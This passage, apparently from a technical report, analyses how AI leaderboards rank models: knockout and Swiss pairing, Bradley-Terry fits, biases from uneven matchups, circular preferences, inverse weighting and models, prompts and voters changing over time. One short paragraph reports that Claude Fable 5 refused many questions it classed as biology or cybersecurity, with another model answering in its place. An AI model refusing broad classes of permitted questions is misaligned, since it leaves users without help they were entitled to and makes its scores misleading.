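Such a large drop in variance produced only a small gain because random error was no longer the main problem. With GPT-4o as the judge, doubling the number of prompts from 250 to 500 raised the baseline method's correlation by 0.001. Most of the remaining disagreement presumably reflects differences between the AI judge and Arena's voters, which no schedule can fix. In simulations without those differences, the knockouts had a clearer lead.

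The experiment does not show that knockouts are a good way to arrange direct matches. Son and colleagues did not test Swiss pairing or random pairs, and random pairs might have done as well. Their comparison also used a single baseline model, and the anchor study suggests that a different one could have changed the result.

Knockouts have their own drawback here because a model uses the same answer to a prompt throughout the bracket, so its matches on that prompt are not independent. A weak model that reaches the later rounds has usually given a better answer than it normally does, so strong models meet it at its best. The fit assumes that the prompt makes no difference, so these matches would tend to make the models look closer in strength than they are.

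Son and colleagues also tested two ways of adding a model to an existing leaderboard. One was a binary search like the placement matches in *Inclusion Arena*, and the other compared the new model with the top-ranked model on every prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, binary search missed the correct rank by 1.72 places on average, and comparison with the top model missed it by 1.39. With GPT-4o mini, the errors were 1.5 and 1.37 places.

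The search divides 500 prompts among about four opponents and, like the best-of-three knockout, keeps only whether the newcomer won or lost each series. The comparison with the leader keeps the full win rate. This difference in ranking rule probably explains much of the gap here, and it outweighed the disadvantage of using the strongest model as an anchor.

### Swiss rounds

Several automated arenas have adopted Swiss pairing to save money. *DR-Arena* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on research tasks, ran four rounds with six agents. *Auto-Arena* (2024) gave each of nine models four opponents and in effect seeded the models by taking their starting order from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Both calculated scores with Bradley-Terry methods instead of the Swiss ranking rule.

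The savings are modest at these sizes. Six agents form 15 pairs, and four rounds without rematches cover 12 of them. Nine models form 36 pairs, and Swiss pairing uses about half. The savings grow quickly with the number of models, and with 300 models, nine rounds would use only 3% of the pairs.

The most elaborate Swiss experiment, *LLM Swiss Round* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), has a different goal. The study, led from ByteDance, simulated contests between 29 models using their existing results on 38 benchmarks. It sorted the benchmarks into 12 rounds, from general knowledge and following instructions to coding and factual accuracy. In each round, the software randomly paired models with the same number of wins, and the model with better results on that round's benchmarks won. Some versions also removed one or more of the models with the fewest wins after each round.

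The software runs this contest 100,000 times and ranks the models by their average number of wins. Two models that meet in a given round always get the same result, so the repeats only average out the randomness in the pairings and eliminations. By contrast, a real Swiss tournament has uncertain match results and is played only once.

Liu and colleagues wanted a ranking that rewards consistent models without anyone having to decide how much each benchmark counts. They tested its stability by setting some of Qwen3-Max's scores to zero, as if the software had failed. With two scores at zero, the model's place in their ranking hardly changed, but it fell to 12th in a ranking by average score. With four at zero, it fell to 10th in their ranking and to 19th by average score.

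The ranking rule explains most of this. When only wins count, a score of zero hurts a model no more than a defeat by one point, and any method that counted rounds won would limit the damage similarly. The two zeros also fell in the same round, so they could directly deprive Qwen3-Max of only one win. Swiss pairing may have reduced the effect further, because a model that loses in the third round meets weaker opponents afterwards, the defect that Csató described in chess.

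Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true ranking to check theirs against, so the experiment can't show whether Swiss pairing makes a ranking more accurate. Their method also doesn't entirely avoid the problem of weighting, because early rounds determine later opponents and, in some versions, which models are eliminated. Whoever chooses the order of the benchmarks therefore still influences how much each one counts.

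## When uneven matchups bias the ranking

Arenas draw some pairs of models far more often than others. Under the sampling weights that LMArena published in May 2025, two top-ten models met about nine times as often as two ordinary ones. Such unequal rates always make some scores more precise than others. The tournament simulations assume that a single strength for each player explains the results and that a known rule sets the opponents. Whether unequal rates also bias the ranking depends on whether these assumptions hold in arenas.

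### When uneven pairing is harmless

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is right, and the site chooses each pair using only the results it has recorded so far. Each battle then contributes two factors to the probability of the whole record:

P(the site draws this pair, given past results) × P(this result, given the pair).

The models' strengths appear only in the probability of each result. The probability of selecting a given pair of models depends on the sampling rule and past results, so it is the same for every possible set of strengths and doesn't affect which set makes the record most probable.

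This argument also covers Swiss tournaments. Strong players face stronger opponents than average, but the fit compares each result with the result expected against that opponent, and the difference averages zero however the organiser chose the pairing. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out the same condition for arenas in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, where the site must choose the pair without knowing anything about the coming vote beyond the prompt and what it has already recorded.

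Prices can make matchups uneven in an equally harmless way. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models play a two-player strategy game, a match cost $1.45 for GPT-5.5 and $0.10 for Grok 4.3, so the same budget buys about 14 times as many matches for the cheaper model. The public leaderboard uses points per match, which ignores opponents' strength. A Bradley-Terry fit corrects for opponents' strength, but its error margins were so wide that those of the top three models overlapped.

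The guarantee holds only in large samples. Suppose a newcomer has a 50% chance of winning each battle, and the operator retires it if it loses the first but otherwise gives it one more. Its recorded win rate will be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, for an average of 37.5%. The average is below 50% because a first loss ends the record, while a first win is followed by another battle that can lower the win rate.

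An arena that shows leading models more often creates a mild form of this bias. For example, a model whose true strength is exactly at the threshold for extra battles gets 3,000 more votes if its score is too high after the first 1,000, but only 1,000 more if its score is too low. Its final score will be about one Elo point too low on average, which is small even by the standards of Arena's leaderboard.

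### Pairings that depend on the prompt

The argument fails when the choice of pair depends on something that affects the result but is left out of the fit. For example, suppose half of all prompts are about coding and half are about writing. A beats B 70% of the time on coding and 30% of the time on writing, so they are equal overall. If the site draws this pair three times as often for coding prompts as for writing prompts, A wins 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of their battles. The fit then puts A 70 Elo points ahead, and collecting more votes doesn't remove the error.

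A site can correct for this only if it records the type of prompt. Nothing in Arena's published policy makes the choice of models depend on the prompt, although its adjustments for "user experience" could allow that.

### Three models in a circle

Even when the site records everything, uneven pairing can also cause bias if a single strength per model cannot describe the results. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of battles. If all three pairs meet equally often, every model wins half its battles, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score.

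Now suppose A and B meet eight times as often as the other pairs. In every ten battles, A wins an average of 8 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 5.2 out of nine, B wins 3.8 out of nine, and C wins one out of two. The fit has to reproduce these totals. C wins half its battles and faces A and B equally often, so its score must be midway between theirs. If A's lead over B is d on the raw scale, then

8 / (1 + e^(−d)) + 1 / (1 + e^(−d/2)) = 5.2.

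The solution is d = 0.332, or 58 Elo points, and the order is A, C, B. If the extra battles are between B and C instead, B comes first, A second and C last. A moderate imbalance is enough to produce much of the effect:

| A–B battles for each battle of the other pairs | A's lead over B (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 4 | 47 |
| 8 | 58 |
| Almost all battles | 70 |

After 10,000 battles at eight to one, the margin of error on A's lead is about ±7 points, so a leaderboard would show A clearly ahead of B. It would also show C 29 points above B, although B wins 60% of its battles against C. Sargent and colleagues point out that when the statistical model is wrong, different sampling rules can produce different rankings from the same preferences, even with unlimited data.

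No schedule could find the correct order of these three models, because there isn't one. All three tie under the definition of a true score that Chiang and colleagues chose for the site, which treats every pair as equally likely to meet.

Pairing neighbours on the leaderboard, as Swiss tournaments do, can lock in an arbitrary order. Suppose early luck puts the models in the order A, B, C, and the site then pairs neighbours eight times as often as it pairs first with last. Since A beats B and B beats C, the scores settle with each model 49 points above the next. Only C's wins over A contradict this order, and the site rarely draws that pair. If early luck had produced the order B, C, A or C, A, B, that order would have lasted too.

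A real Swiss tournament has some protection because it forbids rematches, whereas an arena can draw the same pair thousands of times.

### Wrong rankings without a circle

Results are strongly transitive when, for any two players, the higher-ranked one does at least as well as the other against every opponent. The Bradley-Terry model requires strong transitivity and also fixes how a player's win rates against different opponents relate to each other.

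Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) proved in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that, given strong transitivity and unlimited data, the fit finds the right order if the chance that two players meet is the product of one number for each player. Equal pairing meets this condition. LMArena's weights from May 2025 almost met it too, because each weight was for a single model, not a pair. Giving popular models extra battles is therefore safer than pairing models by how close they are.

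Tang and colleagues also showed how badly other pairings can distort a ranking. Their example has five players, numbered from strongest to weakest, and only four pairings: 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of matches and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else, but the two never meet. Player 3 beats its only opponent, player 5, 99% of the time.

Player 2 would also beat player 5 99% of the time. The fit has to estimate this rate from player 2's 70% win rate against player 4 and player 4's 51% against player 5, which gives 71%. It therefore rates player 3 more than 640 Elo points above player 2. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 matches, the 90% intervals for the two players were hundreds of points apart. The intervals correctly measured the noise in the results but did not show that the rating model was wrong.

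Even if every pair of models meets equally often, the ranking may not match who beats whom when only a weaker form of transitivity holds. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the favourite against both, but B wins 69.5% of its battles overall, so the fit ranks B first. A knockout organiser would probably call A the best player, while someone who wants the model that users will prefer most often might choose B.

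### How well one strength fits real results

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of results, including online chess, professional tennis and 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena battles between 129 AI models. They added two quantities to the fit that should have no predictive value if the Bradley-Terry model is right. The model failed the test on all eight sets, because adding these quantities improved the fit by more than chance would explain.

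The failure was hard to detect in the arena data. The version of the test that worked for most of the games did not detect it, but a version built from ratings that can represent circles rejected the Bradley-Terry model with a p-value of 0.001. A further test, which used each AI model's current Elo rating as the extra quantity, rejected Bradley-Terry far more strongly. But Elo ratings follow recent results, so they would also pick up changes in strength over time, and that rejection may have little to do with circles.

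With an average of about 23,000 battles per model, even a small misfit can be statistically significant. Its size is easier to judge from predictions. Tang and colleagues scored each method by its average loss, a penalty for poor forecasts that is 0.693 for someone who always predicts 50%. They compared Elo ratings with vector ratings, which give each player several numbers instead of one, and with a separate win rate for every pair:

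| Data | Elo | Vector ratings | Separate win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

In the data from Hearthstone, a card game, the players are 27 types of deck. Vector ratings improved on a coin toss by about 2.5 times as much as Elo did, so a single strength rating per deck misses most of what is predictable about which deck wins. In the arena data, vector ratings gave no benefit, and even a vector model fitted to the whole record in hindsight was hardly better than a Bradley-Terry fit.

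This is good evidence that one strength per model described most Chatbot Arena battles well. It is weaker evidence about pairs that rarely met, since they contribute little to an average over all battles. Opponents' ratings in the arena data had a correlation of 0.37, close to the 0.40 in online chess, so most of the evidence comes from battles between models of similar strength. Part of that correlation is probably because models released around the same time were available together.

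### AI judges and game-playing agents

AI judges can be much less consistent on individual prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two AI judges compare the answers of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of prompts in every case, not far below the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Its preferences depended heavily on which answer it saw first.

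Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair among 20 models in both orders. After they averaged the results over prompts, no three models beat each other in a circle. They still found smaller departures from what a single strength score per model would predict. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It won 72%, a difference of about 33 Elo points.

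Mild non-transitivity can distort a ranking when every model faces the same opponent, but Xu and colleagues found that varying the opponents reduced this effect. After correcting for answer length, a round-robin ordered 13 of the 190 model pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, compared with 17 for the usual benchmark with a fixed opponent. Their Swiss-style method, which picks a new model's opponents by its score so far, performed almost as well as the round-robin with about five opponents instead of 19. Mild non-transitivity therefore doesn't seem to rule out Swiss pairing.

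Games between AI agents can contain many more circles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe a simple way to count them when every pair has a winner. In a transitive trio, exactly one player beats both of the others. In a circular trio, nobody does. If player i beats s_i opponents, then s_i(s_i − 1)/2 trios have that player on top, so

circular trios = all trios − the sum of s_i(s_i − 1)/2 over all players.

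*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents to play a card game with hidden cards. Among its 20 best agents, 171 of 1,140 trios (15%) were circular, meaning that A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If coin tosses had decided every match, the expected number would have been 285. Some of these circles may be due to chance, because a close match can go either way.

The order of the agents also depended on what counted as a win. In a playoff, each agent played a 2,000-game match against each of 19 opponents. One agent won eight matches, taking an average of 64.6% of the games, and lost eleven, taking an average of 46.1%. Its large wins put it second in the Bradley-Terry ranking, but it came ninth by matches won.

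A ranking can be stable even if the comparisons behind it contain circles, where A is placed above B, B above C, and C above A. Pokharel and colleagues had three AI models judge which homeless households or emergency patients should get priority. Llama's comparisons contained the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the process.

### What a prediction test can show

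*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of uneven matchups by comparing two sets of human votes. The Chatbot Arena set had 244,978 battles between 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 battles per model. The SLAM set had 2,858 battles between 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

The researchers fitted four ranking methods to a random 75% of each set and used them to predict how many battles each model would win in the other 25%. They measured agreement with an F1 score, for which 1 is perfect:

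| Method | Chatbot Arena | SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method ranks models by following many imaginary walkers who tend to move from losers to winners. Daynauth and colleagues concluded that uneven matchups hurt the Bradley-Terry model and recommended Glicko for large, uneven data sets.

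The test measures how well each method forecasts wins among the pairs the arena drew. It cannot show which ranking is closest to the truth, because the held-out battles have the same uneven matchups as the battles used for fitting. In the circle of three models, the fit to the eight-to-one battles predicts that A will beat B 58% of the time, close to the true 60%. The fit is badly wrong about the other pairs, but they make up only a fifth of the test, so its average error is 4 percentage points. A fit that correctly ties all three models is wrong by 10 points on every pair. The test would therefore favour the biased ranking.

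There is also reason to doubt that uneven matchups caused the low score. Daynauth and colleagues say the fit overestimated the strength of GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, and that this partly explains the score. But a plain fit reproduces each model's number of wins in the data it uses, and a random quarter of so many battles should look much like the rest. How the researchers counted ties or set up the fit may better explain the low score.

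Their comparison of the rankings themselves is more informative. The Bradley-Terry and Glicko rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 on the balanced SLAM data but only 0.81 on the arena data. The two datasets differ in other ways besides their matchups, but the result fits the tournament evidence that the choice of ranking rule matters most when players have faced different opponents.

### Giving rare pairs more weight

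Inverse weighting corrects for unequal sampling by counting each battle 1/π times, where π is the probability that the site draws that pair. In the circle of three, the pair A and B has a probability of 0.8, and each of the other two pairs has 0.1. Out of 10,000 battles, about 8,000 are between A and B, and each counts 1.25 times. Each of the other pairs has about 1,000 battles, which count ten times each. Every pair therefore has a total weight of about 10,000, as if all three pairs had met equally often.

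| Lead (Elo points) | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit | Equal draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 58 ± 7 | 0 ± 11 | 0 ± 10 |
| C over B | 29 ± 16 | 0 ± 16 | 0 ± 10 |

LMSYS used these weights in the fit it published for Chatbot Arena in 2024. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also weights Arena's votes this way, so that common pairs don't dominate its scores.

The correction reduces precision. If there are T battles in total, a pair with probability π has about πT of them, each with a weight of 1/π. The variance of the pair's weighted total is proportional to πT × (1/π)² = T/π, so halving the probability doubles the variance. If the Bradley-Terry model had been right, there would have been no bias to remove, but weighting would still have more than doubled the variance of the comparison between A and B.

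Whether weighting the fit is worthwhile depends on how badly the model fits. Daynauth and colleagues tried a weighted fit on their Chatbot Arena data, and it made a negligible difference. This agrees with the small misfit that Tang and colleagues found.

No weighting can make up for a pair that never met, because there are no results to weight. If A and C from the circle never meet, the weighted fit puts A 70 points above B and B 70 points above C. This fit reproduces every recorded win rate exactly, but it predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time when the true figure is 40%.

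Pairs that the site almost never draws cause similar trouble. Sargent and colleagues proved that if a pair's sampling probability shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the total number of battles. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, likewise assume that every pair's sampling probability is at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if all pairs were equally likely.

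Arena says its reweighted scores are unbiased under any sampling probabilities, but this can be true only if every pair of models has some chance of meeting. In the data up to September 2024, 58% of pairs had never met.

The weights also have to apply to pairs of models. LMArena describes the reweighting in its public code as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly, which doesn't specify whether it weights models or pairs. In the eight-to-one circle, A and B each have nine battles for every two of C's. Weighting by model, by dividing each battle's weight by both models' total battles, would only reduce A's false lead from 58 points to 24.

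A Swiss tournament cannot use inverse weighting if its pairing program allows only one set of pairings for a given set of results, because each pair's probability of being selected in that round is then either 1 or 0. An arena draws pairs at random, so it can favour close contests and still give every pair a chance of being selected, which inverse weighting requires.

Sargent and colleagues propose a way to reduce the precision lost to weighting. An AI judge predicts the votes for every pair on a large set of prompts, and weighted human votes correct the judge's errors. The large weights on rare pairs then multiply only the difference between the vote and the prediction, which is small if the judge predicts well. In experiments with synthetic data, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. The site still has to collect human votes on every pair, because no judge can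 predict individual votes perfectly.

### Margins that allow for a wrong model

The usual margin of error assumes that the model is right. If the fit gives a probability of p, it takes the variance of each result to be p(1 − p). Robust standard errors use the results themselves, by averaging the squared differences between results and predictions. For n battles between two models, the variance of the estimated strength difference becomes

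average squared difference / (n × [p(1 − p)]²).

Statisticians call the general version a sandwich estimate because its formula puts the measured spread between two copies of the same matrix. LMSYS compared this estimate with resampling in a simulation and chose it because its intervals were narrower in large samples.

Ties can make the two methods disagree. If two equal models tie in 30% of battles and a tie counts as half a win, the average squared difference between actual and expected scores is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 instead of 0.25. This makes the robust margin 16% narrower than the usual one.

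Robust standard errors change the margins but not the scores. In the eight-to-one circle, A's lead is still 58 points, and its robust margin is still about ±7. That margin correctly shows how much the lead would vary if the site collected another 10,000 battles in the same proportions, but not how much it would shift if those proportions changed.

### More than one strength per model

Vector ratings can describe a circle directly. In the simplest version, each player i has two numbers, u_i and v_i, and the logarithm of the odds that i beats j is

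u_i × v_j − u_j × v_i.

If every v equals 1, this is u_i − u_j, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The model can represent the cycle of wins if u and v are coordinates and A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle centred on the origin. With a squared radius of 0.468, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Uneven sampling no longer causes bias, because the model can match all three win rates at once.

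Vector ratings need far more data because each player has more numbers to estimate. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, plain Elo usually predicted results better than vector ratings until players had roughly a thousand games or more each, even when the Bradley-Terry model was wrong. Vector ratings also don't produce a leaderboard. They can predict who will win each match, but someone still has to decide how to rank players who beat each other in a cycle.

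Some arenas avoid the Bradley-Terry model where it fits the contest poorly. In Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use it to rate models at chess, but they use a method from game theory for Werewolf, an eight-player game with hidden roles.

Estimating each model's strength separately for each task still produces rankings, and it can remove some circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose a third of prompts are about coding, a third about writing and a third about mathematics. The models rank A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on writing and C, A, B on mathematics, and the higher-ranked model in any pair wins 80% of the time. A's overall win rate against B is then (80% + 20% + 80%) / 3 = 60%. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time, so combining the tasks creates a circle that no single task has.

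Splitting the votes by task leaves fewer for each ranking. Li and colleagues studied Arena votes on 30 leading models in ten task categories. Rating every model separately on every task would take 300 strengths. They instead assume that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences between tasks. With two abilities, the method needs two numbers per model and two per task, or 80 in total. When votes on each task were scarce, it identified the leading models much better than separate Bradley-Terry fits did. It still gives each model a single strength within each task, so a circle of wins within one task would distort its rankings too.

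## When models, prompts and opponents change over time

Arena fits one set of strengths to votes collected over a long period. If a model's strength changes during that time, Arena still uses both old and new results to estimate a single strength for it. The resulting error can spread to models that have not changed.

Suppose models A and B are equally strong but never meet. A plays C in January, and each wins half the battles. C then improves by 40 Elo points, and B plays it in June and wins 44% of the battles. A fit that gives C the same strength in both months puts A level with C and B 40 points below C, so A appears 40 points stronger than B.

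More votes do not reduce the 40-point gap between A and B. They only shrink its margin of error, from about ±30 points with 1,000 battles in each month to ±3 with 100,000.

Other battles can reduce the error. If A and B also play each other as often as each plays C, their direct battles get two-thirds of the weight and the error falls to 13 points. If A and B each play C equally often in both months, C's improvement affects them equally and the error disappears.

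Players have little time to improve during a chess tournament that ends within days, so it mostly avoids the problem of competitors changing in strength. A league season lasts for months, and a team that signs a new goaltender halfway through becomes harder to beat for everyone it plays afterwards. A double round-robin reduces this effect if each pair meets once in each half of the season. An arena has no such schedule, and a new model can only face the current versions of its opponents.

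While an arena collects votes, the model behind a name can change, and so can the other models in the pool, the prompts, the voters, and the software that runs the contests.

### Different models under one name

A company that hosts a model can replace it and keep the name. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, cite earlier research that found large differences in behaviour between the models ChatGPT offered under the same name in March and June 2023. Of the 129 models in Chatbot Arena's public records from May 2023 to August 2024, they found that 106 had names that referred to a dated version or to published weights, neither of which should change. The other 23 names could refer to different models at different times, and about 30% of battles included at least one of these.

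An operator who knows that a model has changed can score the old and new versions separately. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image and gave the original name to the latest version. Scores listed under the original name before and after that change therefore belong to different versions.

A score listed under one model's name may include another model's answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Opus 4.8 answered some requests in place of Claude Fable 5, which refused many questions that it classed as biology or cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, included the substitute's answers in its score. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

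On July 12, 2026, Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes collected since July 1. It gave no reason, but discarding earlier votes is the simplest way to avoid combining two versions of a model in one score.

### Stronger opponents

New models are usually better than old ones. Chen and colleagues found that the average rating of the models in Chatbot Arena's battles rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1067 in August 2024. An unchanged model rated 1067 would have beaten an average opponent 80% of the time at the start of that period and 50% at the end.

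Changes in the pool of opponents make raw win rates misleading, but they do not by themselves bias a Bradley-Terry fit, which accounts for a fixed model winning less often against stronger opponents. The estimated gap between two fixed models therefore stays the same on average, however strong the newcomers are.

The zero point of the scale can still move, because the operator has to choose it. If the average model in each month's battles always scored 1,000, a model that never changed would have lost more than 240 points over those 15 months. Chatbot Arena instead set Mixtral 8x7B's score at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). This holds the scale in place as long as Mixtral stays the same.

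### New prompts

A model with fixed weights can rise or fall in the ranking because people ask different questions. Singh and colleagues tracked the languages of Chatbot Arena's prompts from April 2023 to January 2025. They say English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50%, but their figures for other languages imply a smaller fall, from 76.1% to 56.5%. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

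Even the smaller fall in the share of English prompts could affect rankings. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of battles with English prompts and 45% of battles in other languages. If 76.1% of prompts are in English, the first model wins 56.4% of battles overall and leads by 45 Elo points. If 56.5% are in English, it wins 53.5% and leads by 24. A drop of about 20 points is large on a leaderboard where 87 points separate first place from hundredth.

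Rankings differ between languages. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* fitted separate rankings to votes in different language families. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok 4 ranked last of 52 models in the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this movement is noise, because the study ranked any group with at least 50 votes, and 50 votes are too few even to connect all 52 models through head-to-head comparisons.

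The length of a prompt matters too. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, gave each model a strength that rises or falls in a straight line as prompts get longer:

strength = a + b × (prompt length),

with separate values of a and b for each model. They fitted this to data on five older models from a set of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and the order of the models changed with prompt length. The margins of error also widened, and for long prompts the data could no longer settle the order of several models. Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so reversals at lengths with few votes are weak evidence.

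Arena's prompts have kept changing since these studies collected their data. When Arena began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, it said these battles brought longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. A popular model can also change what people ask. Google's image generator nano-banana drew new traffic to the site, and in September 2025 Arena had to filter requests for pictures out of its vision leaderboard, which ranks models that read images.

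### Stricter voters

Who votes can also change. Arena's video leaderboards once counted votes from a wider community on the chat platform Discord, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

Voters also change their standards. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of votes that marked both answers as bad averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

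Harder prompts explain little of this rise. It was still 1.30 points a month when Chen and colleagues looked only at easy English prompts with no follow-up questions. Among votes from the same network address, it was 1.90 points a month, and people who joined later were stricter from their first recorded vote. People seem to have judged old models more harshly as they got used to better ones.

A ranking depends on which answer voters prefer, and that changed much less. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend between January and August 2024. The margin of error on the change was ±1.9 percentage points, or about 15 Elo points for a typical pair. This rules out a large general shift, but not a smaller one that could still reorder the top of a leaderboard. The share is also an average over many pairs, so a shift that helped some strong models and hurt others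 could cancel out. In 2023, when votes were few, the share fell by several percentage points.

Stricter voting can also compress the scores if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and those votes fall from 70% of the total to 56%, roughly as they did in 2024. If every other vote counts as half a win, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 Elo points to 66, even though it still wins two-thirds of decisive votes. Counting only decisive votes avoids this.

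### Retiring a model partway through

When prompts change, retiring a model can change the ranking of the models that remain. If strengths were fixed, retirement would only stop new information about that model from coming in.

Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulation of four models, A to D, and two types of task. A model's chance of winning depended on the task, so that B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first type of task, and the next 1,000 shifted gradually towards the second. All four models stayed in throughout one version of the simulation, while in the other D was removed after the first 1,000 battles.

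With D gone, B and C ranked higher than they did when every model kept playing, and A and D ranked lower. B rose because it kept the credit for beating D at a task that had become rare, and the fit used that credit to place B above models that were still competing. If each phase had only one type of task and B and D met equally often in both, B would win 55% of their battles, a lead of 35 Elo points. If D retired after the first phase, B's recorded win rate against D would be 90%, a lead of 382 points.

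The simulation shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common. A swing from 90% to 20% equals more than 600 Elo points, far more than the differences between leading models on a chat leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also treat the ranking from all 2,000 battles as the true one. Someone who wants to know which model is best at today's tasks would prefer a ranking from the second phase alone, which might differ from both of the simulation's rankings.

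Retirement is common. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The share it had almost stopped showing was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open-source ones.

They also warn that retiring models could split the comparison graph, which would violate Ford's condition for finite strengths. In a second simulation, with seven models, restricting which pairs could be compared put four models in the wrong rank. Chatbot Arena was far from such a split in September 2024, when its average model had faced 54 opponents, so outdated results are the more realistic danger.

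LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allows the site to remove a model from the leaderboard one month after the public loses access to it, because accurate rankings depend on live comparisons. Since June 2025, the site has kept a public list of the models it retires from battles. Removing a model from the leaderboard corrects the other models' scores only if the site also removes or reweights the retired model's old battles.

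### Giving recent results more weight

Elo updates can track a changing model, and the step size, K, sets how fast. For a player who faces equally strong opponents with correct ratings, each game removes on average a fraction of about 0.00144 × K of any error in the player's rating, but also adds random noise proportional to K.

| K | Games to close half the gap after a sudden change | Typical random error (Elo points) | Lag behind a player who keeps gaining 40 points per 1,000 games |
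|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15 | 53 | 1 |
| 4 | 120 | 19 | 7 |
| 1 | 481 | 9 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 4,816 | 3 | 278 |

No value of K both keeps ratings stable and tracks changes in strength quickly. For the steadily improving player in the last column, a K of about 2.6 gives the smallest combined error, about 18 points. A K of 0.1 would match the margins of about ±6 points at the top of Arena's November leaderboard, but if a model suddenly improved by 40 points, its rating would take almost 5,000 battles to rise by 20.

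Glicko, which Mark Glickman developed for chess, adapts the step to each player. It increases a rating's uncertainty while the player is inactive:

new uncertainty = √(old uncertainty² + c² × t),

where t is the time since the player's last games and c controls how fast the uncertainty grows. With time in months and c at 10, an uncertainty of 30 points grows to 36 after four months. The next result then moves the rating about 44% further than it would have done before the break. Plomecka and colleagues note that Lichess, an online chess site, uses a later version called Glicko-2.

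Whole-history rating, which Rémi Coulom published in 2008, gives each player a separate strength for each date. It penalises large changes between dates and fits the entire history at once, so later results can revise earlier ratings. In the January and June example, C would have two strengths. If the method assumes that a strength typically moves by 15 points in a month, C could easily have moved by 15 × √5, or 34 points, in five months. The margin on the gap between A and B would then be at least ±66 points, however many battles they played. The true gap of zero falls within that margin, but the best estimate is still 40 points because the results contain no evidence that C improved.

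These methods suit people, whose strength usually changes gradually. A model with fixed weights does not learn between matches, and a hosted model changes abruptly when its company replaces it. Plomecka and colleagues therefore use an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit for Game Arena and re-enter a model as a new player when its test software changes. Re-entering a model works only when the operator knows about the change.

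An operator can also discard old votes, as Arena did for Claude Fable 5. Keeping only the latest quarter of a model's votes doubles its margin of error, so discarding the rest is worthwhile only if they would cause a larger error than that. Discarding votes also removes links to models that have since been retired. Arena takes a milder approach with models it tested anonymously before release, marking their scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

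### Reference models

The January and June example lacks battles between C and a model that has not changed. Suppose an unchanged model R plays C in both months and starts out equal to it. C's win rate against R rises from 50% to 56%, which reveals the improvement. About 1,200 battles in each month would give an ordinary statistical test an 80% chance of detecting a 40-point rating change. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 16 times as many.

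Models with published weights make good references because the operator can keep running the same version after its developer replaces it. They become less useful as the field improves, because a battle between models 400 points apart provides only a third as much information as an even one. The operator therefore has to add newer references while the old ones can still compete with them.

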